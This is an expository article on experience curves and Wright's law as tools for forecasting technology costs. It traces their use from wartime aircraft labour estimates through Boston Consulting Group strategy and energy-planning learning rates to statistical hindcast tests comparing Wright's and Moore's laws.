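# Experience curves and Wright's law as forecasting tools for technology costs

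## Wright's study of aircraft costs and the first learning curves, 1936 to 1963

An experience curve plots the unit cost of a product against its cumulative production, the total number of units made since the first one. For many manufactured goods, the curve drops steeply at first and then ever more slowly. Wright's law, named after the American aeronautical engineer Theodore P. Wright, is the hypothesis that each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by the same percentage. Aircraft makers were the first to rely on it, using it to estimate labour. The Boston Consulting Group extended it to total cost in the 1960s, and energy planners and forecasters of computing costs have since adopted it.

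The learning curve appeals to forecasters because it requires only a record of past costs and quantities and a line fitted to them. To estimate a future cost from engineering, they would have to foresee each change in tools, design and working method. From the beginning, people have questioned how accurate the curve's forecasts are and whether production itself causes the fall in cost.

### The formula

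Wright's law is y = B x^(-w), where y is unit cost, x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit, and w is a positive number that sets how fast cost falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log B - w log x. The curve is therefore a straight line with slope -w when plotted on paper with logarithmic scales on both axes, and a forecaster can extend it with a ruler.

When x doubles, the cost becomes B (2x)^(-w), which is the old cost times 2^(-w). That factor does not depend on B or x, so it is the same at the tenth unit as at the ten-thousandth. It is called the progress ratio, and the learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, 1 - 2^(-w). With w = 0.322, the progress ratio is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. Engineers name the curve after its progress ratio, so this is an "80% curve", and a 70% curve is steeper.

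Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20% and costs $100 a unit when cumulative production stands at 1,000.

| Cumulative production | Unit cost | Units added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100.00 | |
| 2,000 | $80.00 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | $64.00 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | $51.20 | 4,000 |
| 16,000 | $40.96 | 8,000 |

Each further 20% cut in cost takes twice as many additional units as the last. The formula also doesn't include time. A factory that adds 1,000 units a year reaches 8,000 units, and a cost of $51.20, after seven years; one that adds 3,500 a year takes two. Anyone who wants the cost in a given year must first forecast production up to that year, and any error in that forecast carries over to the cost forecast. The effect is fairly small, since if cumulative production turns out to be half of what the forecaster expected, cost on this curve is 25% above the forecast.

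### Wright's airplanes

Wright, who worked for the Curtiss aircraft company, published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936) in the *Journal of the Aeronautical Sciences*. The article took up a question people were discussing in the mid-1920s, whether mass production could make airplanes economical for private owners. The answer depended on how cost changes with quantity. Billon (1960), in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*, quotes Wright as saying that he started the curve in 1922 with "two or three points" from earlier production of the same model in different quantities, used it for estimates, and corrected it as more data came in. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) describe the data as production costs from the First World War, though the passage in Billon doesn't mention war production. Whatever their source, two or three points were too few to test the curve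 well.

Wright may not have been the first to discover the learning curve. Two later writers credited Leslie McDill, who commanded McCook Field, an airfield near Dayton, Ohio, in 1925, but neither named a source and McDill never published.

The article treats labour, materials and overhead as separate costs, each of which falls as quantity rises. For labour Wright found an exponent of 0.322, hence the 80% curve, and gave four reasons for it:

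- Workers become more proficient.
- A larger run spreads the time for setting up machines and fixtures over more aircraft.
- A larger run justifies more tooling, which saves labour.
- With more tooling and standard procedures, less skilled workers can do the job.

Material costs fell more slowly. Raw material costs followed a 95% curve, a learning rate of only 5%. The cost of purchased parts fell faster, which Wright attributed to their larger share of labour. Part of the saving came from reducing waste, which fell from 25 or 30% of the cost of purchased material in runs of 25 to 50 airplanes to 20% in a run of 100. Better cutting and cheaper bulk purchasing also helped.

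Wright's y was the average labour per airplane over the whole run so far, not the labour in the latest airplane, and this has caused confusion ever since. J. R. Crawford, who worked on the subject at Lockheed in the 1940s, applied the same formula to the individual unit instead. If the first airplane takes 100 units of labour, the hundredth takes about 23 on an 80% curve of Crawford's kind. On Wright's, 23 is the average of the first hundred, and the hundredth itself takes only about 15. An estimator who uses an "80% curve" without checking which kind it is can be wrong by a third, even before accounting for any real uncertainty.

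According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright assumed no major design changes during the run, and the slope of his total cost curve for an airplane changed at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, a report for the research organisation RAND, pointed out that a sum of several costs can follow a straight line on logarithmic axes only if every component has the same slope. Wright's components had different slopes, so the curve for their total should bend. For example, if half of an airplane's cost is labour on an 80% curve and half is raw material on a 95% curve, the next doubling of cumulative output cuts total cost by 12.5%. Five doublings later, labour is a much smaller share of the cost, and a doubling cuts the total by only about 9.5%. A forecaster who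 had fitted a straight line to the early part of the curve would by then predict costs that are too low.

### Planning for war

Labour, factory space and materials were all short during the war, and the formula suited planners because it let them estimate how much labour an order of aircraft would need. If average hours per airplane follow an 80% curve, doubling an order raises total hours by only 60% (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). The US Army Air Forces required manufacturers to report production data, and by the end of the war, Billon writes, hundreds of aircraft plants were using the curve. The Air Force went on using it to negotiate prices, check contractors' progress and estimate how much a plant could produce in a mobilisation.

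The wartime records also gave analysts their first large body of evidence. In 1947, Crawford and a colleague, Strauss, fitted curves to 118 aircraft models and found an average progress ratio of 79.7%. The ratios were 79% for fighters and 77% for bombers and transports. Dos Reis (1977), in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, suggests that this study probably established the 80% rule in the industry. A. D. Searle of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a ratio of 80% for merchant ships. Reductions per doubling ranged from 10 to 26% and varied more between yards than between types of vessel. In Britain, Mensforth (1947), in *Airframe Production*, found progress ratios between 75 and 85% for airframes.

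Kenneth Middleton, also at the Bureau, studied the same American industry in the same war but concluded that 70% was more representative. Middleton counted pounds of airframe produced by a plant, whereas Crawford and Strauss counted airplanes of a given model, which may account for part of the gap. The gap is large for a forecaster, because over the seven doublings from the eighth unit to roughly the thousandth, a 79.7% curve cuts hours to 20% of the original figure, while a 70% curve cuts them to 8%.

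### Alchian's test

An average slope that fits well across airplanes may still give a poor forecast for a particular one, and the economist Armen Alchian measured the difference. Alchian (1963) explains in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* that the work began in 1948 with a search for the costs of alternative weapon systems. The airframe data showed that it was a potentially embarrassing mistake to relate cost to the rate of output while ignoring the number of items already produced. Alchian finished the paper for RAND by 1949, but it drew on classified data, and *Econometrica* published it only in 1963, when economists were building the effect of cumulative output into formal theory.

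Alchian's data came from the Air Force's *Source Book* of wartime airframe production, which covers military models from 1940 to mid-1945. Boeing's main plant for the B-17 bomber was one of 22 factories in the sample, according to Mishina, a later historian of that plant. Alchian asked how well a planner would have done with different kinds of curves. Colasuonno reports that the weighted average error over the first 1,000 airplanes was 25% with an average curve for the whole industry or for the type of aircraft, and 22% with a curve fitted to the manufacturer's own past performance.

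The second figure is more discouraging, because using a firm's own record instead of an industry average reduced the error by only three percentage points, when one would expect it to be a far better guide. On an order that a planner expects to take 10 million hours, the remaining error is more than 2 million hours, or about a thousand people working for a year. This is the error when the number of airplanes is known, and a planner who also had to guess how many the plant would have built by a certain date would do worse. In the RAND version, Alchian called the fall in labour cost "indisputable" but left the use of the function for planning and forecasting open to question.

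Alchian found no sign of the decline stopping within the range of the data, although several analysts thought the curve must flatten out. Billon adds that labour per aircraft was still falling at Boeing after six thousand B-17s. Neither observation shows what would happen over a much longer run, as Alchian also cautioned.

Planning with the curve may have produced the pattern in all of this evidence. If managers set labour budgets from an 80% curve, and foremen work to the budgets, the records will show an 80% curve. Billon tested for this with 54 products from three manufacturers in the American Midwest that did not plan with the curve. Most of the products still showed regular declines, and in 50 of the 54 the correlation with a straight line on logarithmic axes was above 0.90. So planning does not create the pattern, although it may well make it more regular.

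Billon's forecasts were more accurate than Alchian's because Billon waited until the first few lots were finished, estimated the slope from those, and projected the rest. The error was under 7% in about 70% of the 54 cases and between 20 and 25% in four. Slopes from earlier products were a poor guide to those of new ones, even within one firm. Billon concluded that the curve is of limited use before production starts and becomes useful soon after. That makes it less helpful in deciding whether to begin a programme, since the decision comes before production.

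Defence cost analysts still use the curves routinely, but a curve that fits past data well can still forecast poorly. Johnstone (2022), in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*, cites 2008 work by Fox and colleagues on close to ideal conditions, with an almost identical product made in one factory in large lots, without breaks or design changes. Even then, an excellent fit to past labour hours did not guarantee a reliable projection of later ones.

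### Why the hours fall

The term "learning curve" properly refers to labour hours within one plant or product line. Workers do get better with practice, as the name suggests, and Crawford thought this the most important cause of the fall in hours, mainly because people find ways to leave out wasted motion. But most psychologists whom Billon reviewed expected an individual's output to level off after some weeks on a task, while labour hours per aircraft kept falling over thousands of units. The record of Consolidated Vultee, which built the B-24 bomber, also suggests that practice was not the only cause. The company lost experienced men to the draft and replaced them with thousands of untrained workers, yet within about a year of April 1942 it had raised output two and a half times with only 10% more production workers.

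Better tooling is an alternative explanation for the fall in labour hours. Middleton credited standard models, specialised hand tools and the division of work into simple jobs. If tools replace labour, a curve of labour hours exaggerates the saving because it leaves out the cost of the tools. G. W. Carr, an analyst at the aircraft maker McDonnell, described two competitors with nearly identical total costs, although one used many man-hours and few tools and the other spent heavily on tooling.

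Redesign may also explain some of the fall in cost, as engineers simplify parts, correct drawings and remove errors. They can do some of this work before the first unit is built, so a steep curve may reflect poor preparation. A Boeing study that Colasuonno cites found that thorough preparation lowers the cost of the first airplane and leaves less to improve, which makes the slope flatter.

Larger batches and faster production also cut hours, by spreading set-up time and letting workers specialise. Mensforth compared two British factories that made the same aircraft with similar equipment. One made 15 a week and the other 55, and the second needed half the man-hours per aircraft. A higher rate also builds experience faster, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rate from the effect of experience.

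All of these causes can produce the same w, so the formula cannot distinguish between them, but they have different consequences for a forecast. Savings from large batches should shrink if orders fall, even as cumulative production keeps rising. The gains from practice can also fade. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that a commercial aircraft maker's costs did not fit the simple rule that unit cost must decline with cumulative production. A model in which experience depreciates over time fitted much better. Some of the decline might also have happened without the extra production. Mishina chose the B-17 programme partly because it was too short for general technical progress to interfere, but in a 2022 statistical study of wartime production, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute only about half of the fall in cost to experience and the rest to a trend over time.

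## The experience curve in business strategy and energy planning, 1966 to 2007

Aircraft planners mostly used the curve to estimate labour within a single plant. In 1966 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy founded by Bruce Henderson, extended it to a product's total cost, and to whole industries as well as single firms. BCG called this version the experience curve to distinguish it from the aircraft makers' learning curve.

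In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, Henderson recalls how the idea took shape. One client in a process industry had cut its costs for years but was still only a marginal competitor, apparently because it was following larger rivals down a cost curve. In a television parts factory, the costs of colour and monochrome parts improved at very different rates, although the same workers made both. A curve could explain this if cumulative production of the newer colour parts was doubling faster. The main evidence came from semiconductors. BCG compared price data from an industry association with the industry's cumulative volume. Some prices, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily by about 25% with each doubling of cumulative volume, while others stayed flat for long periods and then dropped steeply.

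In a 1968 essay, BCG wrote that costs fell by 20 to 30% with each doubling of cumulative production in many industries, and that the decline continued "without limit". These costs included research, advertising, sales and overhead. That range is wide for a long-range forecast. After ten doublings, a product's cost would be 11% of its starting level at a 20% learning rate, but 3% at a 30% rate.

According to the essay, the reductions were "not necessarily automatic", because they depended on competent managers who kept forcing costs down. This caveat is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If costs don't fall, a defender can blame the managers, and Henderson did later call the absence of the effect "almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding". A forecaster also can't know in advance which firms will have good managers.

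### The argument for market share

BCG's clients cared more about beating their rivals than about forecasting. If a firm's costs depend on its own cumulative production, the firm that sells the most gains experience fastest and eventually has the lowest costs. It can then undercut its rivals or earn more at the same price. Market share is easiest to win while a product is new, because cumulative production doubles quickly then. So a firm should set a low price at first, even below its current cost, and recover the money later.

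Suppose firm A has made 400,000 units and firm B 100,000, and both are on the same curve with a learning rate of 20%. A is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of B's. If B's cost is $100, A's is $64, and at a market price of $90, A earns $26 a unit while B loses $10. A stays 36% cheaper as long as it sells four units for every one of B's. But if each firm sells another 400,000 units, A's cost falls to $51 and B's to about $60, so A is only 14% cheaper. Henderson therefore advised firms to defend their market share, whatever the expense, for as long as growth exceeded the expected rate of return. He also thought that a firm should probably not sell a new product unless it could price it low enough to dominate its segment.

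The argument holds only if experience stays inside the firm. If B can hire A's engineers, buy the same machines and copy the design, both firms learn from all 500,000 units and A's advantage disappears. BCG's semiconductor data could not show whether experience stayed inside firms, because they compared industry prices with industry volume. Henderson did, however, publish a chart of individual firms' output, using data on General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers that antitrust litigation had made public. Even if experience stays private, the advice can't work for every firm. If three firms all price to dominate a market, at least two will give up profits without gaining dominance.

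By the 1980s many managers had lost faith in the curve. Henderson (1984), in *The Application and Misapplication of the Experience Curve*, acknowledged a crisis of confidence but blamed managers who had misunderstood the curve. *Diagnosing the Experience Curve*, a review of the measurement problems, stated that few strategy concepts were more likely to mislead, but still described the curve as useful where scale, technology and learning strongly affect costs.

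### Why prices depart from costs

Most experience curves use price data because firms rarely publish their costs. Samadi (2018), in *The experience curve theory and its application in the field of electricity*, reviewed 67 studies of power technologies and found that almost all used price as a proxy for cost. Competition should keep prices close to costs, but the two can diverge for years.

In *The Experience Curve Reviewed*, a 1974 essay in BCG's *Perspectives* series, Henderson explained how prices can fail to keep pace with falling costs. The leading firm holds its price steady while its costs fall, so its margin widens and attracts new competitors. They start with high costs but grow faster than the leader, so they cut their costs faster. Eventually an aggressive entrant, or a recession that leaves factories idle, forces the price down, and it falls faster than cost until margins have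 shrunk. Henderson found this pattern in gas ranges and polyvinyl chloride, whereas the prices of crushed limestone and integrated circuits had fallen steadily.

Fitting a curve to the wrong years can produce a very bad forecast. *Learning Curves and Technology Assessment* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2002) reports that the price of solar modules in the European Union fell by 16% per doubling at first, by 47% during the shakeout, and by 21% once the market had settled. Over three more doublings, the shakeout rate would reduce the price to 15% of its starting level, while the later rate would reduce it only to 49%. For Californian wind power, the paper reports a learning rate of 18% with data starting in 1981 and 34% with data starting in 1985.

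Henderson's account is plausible, but in most such cases nobody outside the firms could see the costs. Without cost data, one can explain almost any price history, however irregular, by assuming that costs followed a smooth curve.

### The Model T and the limits of one design

William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne challenged the strategy in *Limits of the Learning Curve*, a 1974 *Harvard Business Review* article that used Ford's Model T as its main example. The car had followed the curve well. McDonald and Schrattenholzer give a learning rate of 14% for its price between 1909 and 1918. But according to AcaWiki's summary of the article, Ford had fitted its factories so closely to one design that it needed a year to retool them for the next car, the Model A. Abernathy and Wayne concluded that a firm focused on minimising cost becomes less able to innovate or to respond to competitors' innovations.

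A defender could reply that the Model T's price fell as the curve predicts, so the example counts against the strategy but not the forecast. In a 2013 retrospective, BCG described successful firms as jumping repeatedly from one experience curve to the next, which concedes much of the objection.

The jumps are also a problem for forecasters, because the old curve can't be used to predict when one will come. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, note that Ford's later models performed better and cost more, and that an extrapolation may hold only while the product has to meet the same criteria. A change of product can also make a curve look too steep. BCG's retrospective reports that laser diode prices fell 40 to 45% per doubling, but the prices it uses range from about $30,000 for fibre amplifiers to $1.30 for CD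 lasers. McDonald and Schrattenholzer list a fall of 23% for Sony's production costs. The two datasets cover different years, and one records prices while the other records costs, but the change of product probably explains part of the gap.

### Experience or scale?

Costs may fall because of the annual rate of production rather than cumulative production, as Goddard (1982) argued in *Debunking the Learning Curve*. Growing demand gives a manufacturer the money and opportunity to mechanise and install larger batch equipment, and without growth both largely stop.

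While output grows steadily, the two explanations fit the data equally well. If output has long grown by 25% a year, cumulative production is always five times the latest year's output, so the two double together. A cost that falls by 20% with each doubling of one therefore falls by 20% with each doubling of the other. The explanations' predictions differ only when the growth rate changes. If this factory's output levels off at 100,000 units a year when it has made 500,000 in total, cumulative production doubles over the next five years. Wright's law then predicts a 20% lower cost, while Goddard's hypothesis predicts no change.

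A fall in output is also hard to interpret. Lockheed built 41 of its L-1011 airliners in 1974 but only six in 1976, and the real cost of each rose, as Goddard's hypothesis would predict. McDonald and Schrattenholzer report a different explanation, that Lockheed lost knowledge when it laid off experienced workers and later had to train new ones. *Learning Curves, Production Rate, and Program Costs* (1979) noted that empirical studies almost always considered only the production rate or only the size of the order, although theory suggested that both affect cost.

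BCG's defenders could answer that a curve for total cost includes economies of scale by design. McDonald and Schrattenholzer make a similar case for long-range energy models, where a single rate that combines learning and scale may be as reliable as separate rates. This argument is reasonable as long as output keeps growing, but it is a weaker defence of a subsidy, because savings from scale may not outlast the demand that the subsidy created. Researchers did not test Goddard's hypothesis across many technologies until 2013.

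### Energy planners adopt the curve

Most early energy models assumed that costs would fall on a fixed schedule. Groups at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, Chalmers University in Sweden and the US Department of Energy began replacing these schedules with experience curves. In the new models, a technology becomes cheaper only if people install it, so buying it while it is still expensive can pay off later. Lafond and colleagues note that governments often justify support for an industry in the same way, by arguing that it moves the industry down its learning curve until it can compete.

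The extra spending needed to make a technology competitive depends heavily on its learning rate. McDonald and Schrattenholzer give the example of a technology that costs $2 per watt and must reach $1 to compete. With a learning rate of 20%, it gets there at 9 gigawatts of cumulative capacity, after $2 billion of extra spending, but with 10% it needs 96 gigawatts and $16 billion. Planners could easily misjudge the learning rate by that much, since the 42 energy learning rates that McDonald and Schrattenholzer collected have a median of about 16%, but a fifth of them are below 6%.

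Samadi's later review shows how much the rates vary by technology.

| Technology | Studies | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 28 | mostly 15 to 25% |
| Onshore wind, global data | 30 (including regional studies) | 10 to 19% in older studies, 2 to 8% in newer ones |
| Offshore wind | 2 | 0 to 3% |
| Biomass | 3 | 2 to 15% |
| Coal plants | 3 | 6 to 12% |
| Gas plants | 2 | -13 to 25% |
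| Nuclear plants | 3 | -49 to 22% |

Costs have generally fallen faster for small units that factories can make in large, identical batches than for large plants that crews assemble on site. The fall in onshore wind costs slowed in the 2000s, when steel and copper became more expensive and a shortage of turbines let manufacturers charge more. But most studies overstate the slowdown because they measure cost per unit of capacity, and newer turbines produce more electricity from the same capacity. McDonald and Schrattenholzer list a learning rate of 8% for the cost of Danish turbines per unit of capacity and 18% for the cost of wind electricity in the European Union.

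These rates probably overstate what deployment alone achieves. Samadi cites a review by de la Tour and colleagues that found considerably lower rates for solar when studies also accounted for other influences on cost. Healey found substantially lower learning rates for several energy technologies after removing the effect of larger plants and units. Causality may also run in reverse, since people buy more solar panels when research or cheaper materials bring the price down.

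### Coal and nuclear power

Coal-fired electricity had one of the longest records of falling costs of any energy technology. McNerney and colleagues reconstructed its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006. Between 1902 and 1970 the cost per kilowatt-hour fell by 90%, and over half of the fall came from plants that turned more of the coal's energy into electricity. By 2006 the cost had risen by 57%. Construction had become more expensive, partly because new laws required pollution controls, and average efficiency had levelled off at about a third in the 1960s.

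The price of coal did not follow an experience curve. It rose and fell for over a century with no clear trend, and "Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future" could not reject the hypothesis that it was a random walk. The paper argues that this is expected of a traded commodity, because speculators would act on any decline they could predict. Fuel therefore sets a floor under the cost of coal power. If fuel is half of the total, even free power plants could cut the cost by no more than half. Asher's objection to the aircraft curves applies with more force here, because one component of the cost, fuel, has no slope at all.

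For nuclear power, the learning rate depends on which plants the analyst includes. Samadi reports one study that found a rate of 22% for American plants built between 1960 and 1973, and another that found a rate of -49% for plants completed between 1971 and 1978, meaning that cost rose by about half with each doubling. Two doublings would cut costs to 61% of their starting level at the first rate and raise them to 222% at the second. In France the rate was -17% between 1978 and 2002. McDonald and Schrattenholzer, however, list a rate of 5.8% for plants in industrialised countries from 1975 to 1993.

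Goff, in *Understanding learning curves*, takes negative rates as a sign that something is wrong with the model, and rejects the inference that nuclear power can never pay. Charles Komanoff, who calculated the -49% rate, explained it by regulation. As the number of reactors grew, regulators tightened the safety rules, and each new plant cost more. Builders may still have been learning despite this. An analysis of French and American plants, cited by Samadi, found that costs fell by about 10 to 12% per doubling when the same firm repeatedly built the same type of reactor. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, also point to South Korea as evidence that local learning is possible. The nuclear record therefore doesn't show that experience is worthless, but a forecaster who looked only at experience would have missed the larger influence on cost.

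### Which technologies get a curve

An analyst can fit a curve only to a product whose cumulative sales have doubled several times, and products that stay expensive seldom last that long. Suppose six of ten technologies have a learning rate of 20%, while the other four never fall in cost and soon leave the market. The average learning rate among the survivors would be 20%, although the average for all ten was 12%. Henderson came close to admitting this in his 1968 essay when he observed that competition produces "survivors who achieve the full potential".

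Researchers' choices add to the bias. Samadi found 30 studies of onshore wind and 28 of solar power, but only three each of nuclear and coal. Several other studies had documented rising nuclear costs without calculating a learning rate, so the tally excludes them. Dutton and Thomas's well-known 1984 survey of learning rates in manufacturing included only one case of rising costs, the L-1011.

The problem is less serious for a technology with a long record, such as solar modules, than for a new one whose forecasters must borrow a rate from elsewhere. Atouife and Jenkins use 20% for the stacks in hydrogen electrolysers, with 15% and 25% as their low and high cases. This is partly reasonable, because factories mass-produce the stacks much as they do solar modules. But about half of McDonald and Schrattenholzer's 42 rates are lower than even the low case.

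## Testing the forecasts against the record, 2008 to 2022

Energy planners put experience curves into their models before anyone had measured how well the curves forecast costs across many technologies. Since a close fit to past costs doesn't guarantee a good forecast, researchers turned to hindcasting. The analyst picks a past date, fits the curve to the data available by then, forecasts the later costs, and compares the forecasts with the actual costs.

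### Alberth's test

*Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) hindcast the prices of 12 technologies, including solar modules, memory chips, Brazilian ethanol and the Model T. It measured the horizon in doublings of cumulative production, so the test didn't depend on predicting when each doubling would come. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were about as likely to be too high as too low. Six doublings ahead, the average error was about 5%, but only four technologies had records long enough to include, and large errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

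A forecast whose logarithmic errors average zero still underestimates the average cost in dollars. Suppose the forecast is $1 a unit and the true cost is equally likely to be $2 or 50 cents. The logarithmic errors sum to zero, but the average cost is $1.25, so a budget of $1 a unit will on average be 25 cents too low.

Alberth also used the curves to estimate how much extra spending a technology would need before it could compete, but these estimates were poor. For Brazilian ethanol, the forecast of the total did not come within a factor of ten until about 70% of the money had been spent. Estimates for gas-fired power plants were also sometimes off by a factor of ten or more, although forecasts of their electricity cost two doublings ahead had missed by no more than 18%. An experience curve is nearly flat by the time it approaches a competitor's price, so a small error in cost becomes a large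 error in the quantity needed to reach that price.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that a version of a paper published in 2008 compared experience with a simple time trend and found experience a vastly better predictor. Later tests with more technologies did not reproduce that result.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

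Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected every dataset they could find that recorded both cost and production for at least ten years without a gap. This gave them 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and other industries, with series of 10 to 39 years. They tested six hypotheses:

- **Wright's law:** cost falls as a power of cumulative production.
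- **Lagged Wright's law:** the same, but with cumulative production up to the previous year.
- **Generalized Moore's law:** cost falls exponentially with calendar time, y = B e^(-mt). The name comes from Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.
- **Goddard's law:** cost falls as a power of the current year's output.
- **The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen law:** cost depends on both the current year's output and earlier cumulative production.
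- **Nordhaus's law:** cost depends on both calendar time and cumulative production, a combination that comes from the economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*.

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues took every possible starting year, fitted each law to the data up to then, and forecast every later year in the record. Nordhaus's law fitted the past well but gave large and erratic forecast errors, a sign of overfitting. It uses both time and cumulative production, which usually rise together, so a regression can attribute the change in cost to them in many different proportions that fit the past equally well but give different forecasts. Nagy and colleagues therefore dropped Nordhaus's law and analysed 37,745 forecast errors from the other five laws.

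The root error is the square root of the absolute base-10 logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost. For all five laws, it started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With typical values of 0.17 and 0.025, the root error ten years ahead is 0.42. Squaring that gives 0.176, and 10 to the power 0.176 is about 1.5, so actual cost differs from the forecast by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

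| Years ahead | Root error | Actual cost differs from forecast by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 2.8 |

If the forecast for ten years ahead is $100, a cost of $67 or $150 would be an ordinary miss.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, and the difference between them was of borderline statistical significance at long horizons. Goddard's law was significantly worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information that annual output lacks. But it was not much worse, and annual output rarely fell in these records, so they contain few cases that could distinguish the effect of scale from that of experience.

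Wright's law may lose its narrow lead in practice, because the hindcasts used recorded cumulative production, whereas a real forecaster has to guess future production. Forecast errors also differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### Why Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tie

The two laws make opposite claims about the cause of progress, so one might expect the data to favour one of them clearly. Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why they might not. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, x = A e^(gt), while cost falls exponentially, y = B e^(-mt). The first equation gives t = (1/g) log(x/A). Putting this into the second gives

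y = B (x/A)^(-m/g),

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Any technology with steady growth and a steady fall in cost will therefore follow Wright's law, whatever made the cost fall.

Nagy and colleagues measured w, m and g separately for each technology and found that w was close to m/g. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the price fell at a logarithmic rate of m = 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at g = 0.318. Sahal's identity therefore gives w = 0.381, and the direct estimate is 0.380. For wind turbines, whose production grew much less steadily, the identity gives 0.106 and the direct estimate is 0.071.

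The same table shows why w can be misleading as a measure of learning. For milk, w is 2.59, which implies a learning rate of 83%, but dairy farmers did not learn that fast. The exponent is large because milk improved by about 2% a year (on a measure of performance that stands in for cost), and this is divided by the growth in cumulative production, which was only 0.7% a year.

Annual output is often erratic, but cumulative production is smoother because it is a running total. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues show that if output grows at an average logarithmic rate g with yearly fluctuations of size s, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates by only about s times the square root of tanh(g/2). With g = 0.25 and s = 0.20, that is 0.07, about a third of s, so the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost linearly with time.

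The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose a product has w = 0.32 and its cumulative production has been growing at a logarithmic rate of 0.25 a year, or 28%. Its cost has been falling at 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, or about 8% a year, and both laws fit. The table shows what happens to a cost of $100 over the next ten years if growth continues at the same rate, doubles or slows.

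| Growth of cumulative production (log rate) | Yearly fall, Wright | Yearly fall, Moore | Cost after ten years, Wright | Cost after ten years, Moore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 8% | $45 | $45 |
| 0.50 | 15% | 8% | $20 | $45 |
| 0.10 | 3% | 8% | $73 | $45 |

A forecaster who expects production to keep growing exponentially can use either Wright's law or Moore's law, and Moore's is simpler because it needs no production forecast. A government that wants to know whether a subsidy will lower costs needs to know what happens when production departs from that trend, and the two laws' similar accuracy on past data doesn't answer that question. Solar and wind power have not yet provided a clean test either. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) finds that their global deployment has not significantly departed from exponential growth.

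### How wide the error bars should be

Nagy and colleagues fitted trend lines, which treat each year's deviation as temporary. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used a random walk with drift. Their forecast starts from the latest cost and assumes it will keep changing at its average past rate, and any unexpected change shifts all later costs. This method made forecasts from Moore's law more accurate, especially at short horizons, and gave a formula for the size of the errors.

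Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested their formula for forecast error on 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of one year's surprise to carry over into the next. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict.

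Farmer and Lafond tested 53 technologies. They had begun with 66 but removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose which to remove using the full records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so the measured errors probably understate the risk of investing in a new technology.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law, using 51 products. In its simplest form, their formula for the expected squared error, in natural logarithms, is

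s² × (T + F²/P).

Here s is the size of the yearly noise in cost, T is the number of years ahead, F is the total logarithmic growth of cumulative production over those years, and P is the sum of the squares of past yearly growth rates. The first term in the bracket accounts for the noise that will accumulate over the forecast period. The second accounts for uncertainty about the slope, which the forecaster has estimated from a short record.

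Suppose the noise is 0.1, the forecaster has five past growth rates of 0.25 each, and the horizon is ten years. If growth continues at 0.25, F (the sum of the future growth rates) is 2.5 and P (the sum of the squared past growth rates) is 0.3125, so F²/P is 20. The expected squared error is 0.01 × (10 + 20) = 0.30. Its square root is 0.55, and e^0.55 is about 1.7, so roughly two outcomes in three should lie within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast. With 40 past growth rates instead of five, the factor would be 1.4.

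If cumulative production grows twice as fast as before, F doubles and F²/P rises to 80. The squared error becomes 0.90, and the factor rises to about 2.6. So the forecast is least certain when a policy changes production growth most, which is also when the planner has the strongest reason to prefer Wright's law to Moore's. The formula also assumes that the planner knows future production exactly and that Wright's law is true.

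Wright's law again did only slightly better than Moore's law in the hindcasts. Its advantage was mainly at the longest horizons, for which there were few forecasts.

### Nordhaus's objection

The tie doesn't settle whether production lowers costs at all. Nordhaus argued that researchers can't use the usual data to separate learning from technical change that would have happened anyway, and that estimates of learning will generally be too high. One reason is reverse causality, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

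An analyst can find a learning rate for a product even when making more units has no effect on its cost. For example, outside advances might lower the cost by 5% a year. If demand has an elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and also grows by 3% a year for unrelated reasons, then sales grow by 8% a year. In the long run, cumulative production grows at the same rate. It doubles every 8.7 years, and in that time cost falls by 35%. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find a straight line and report a learning rate of 35%.

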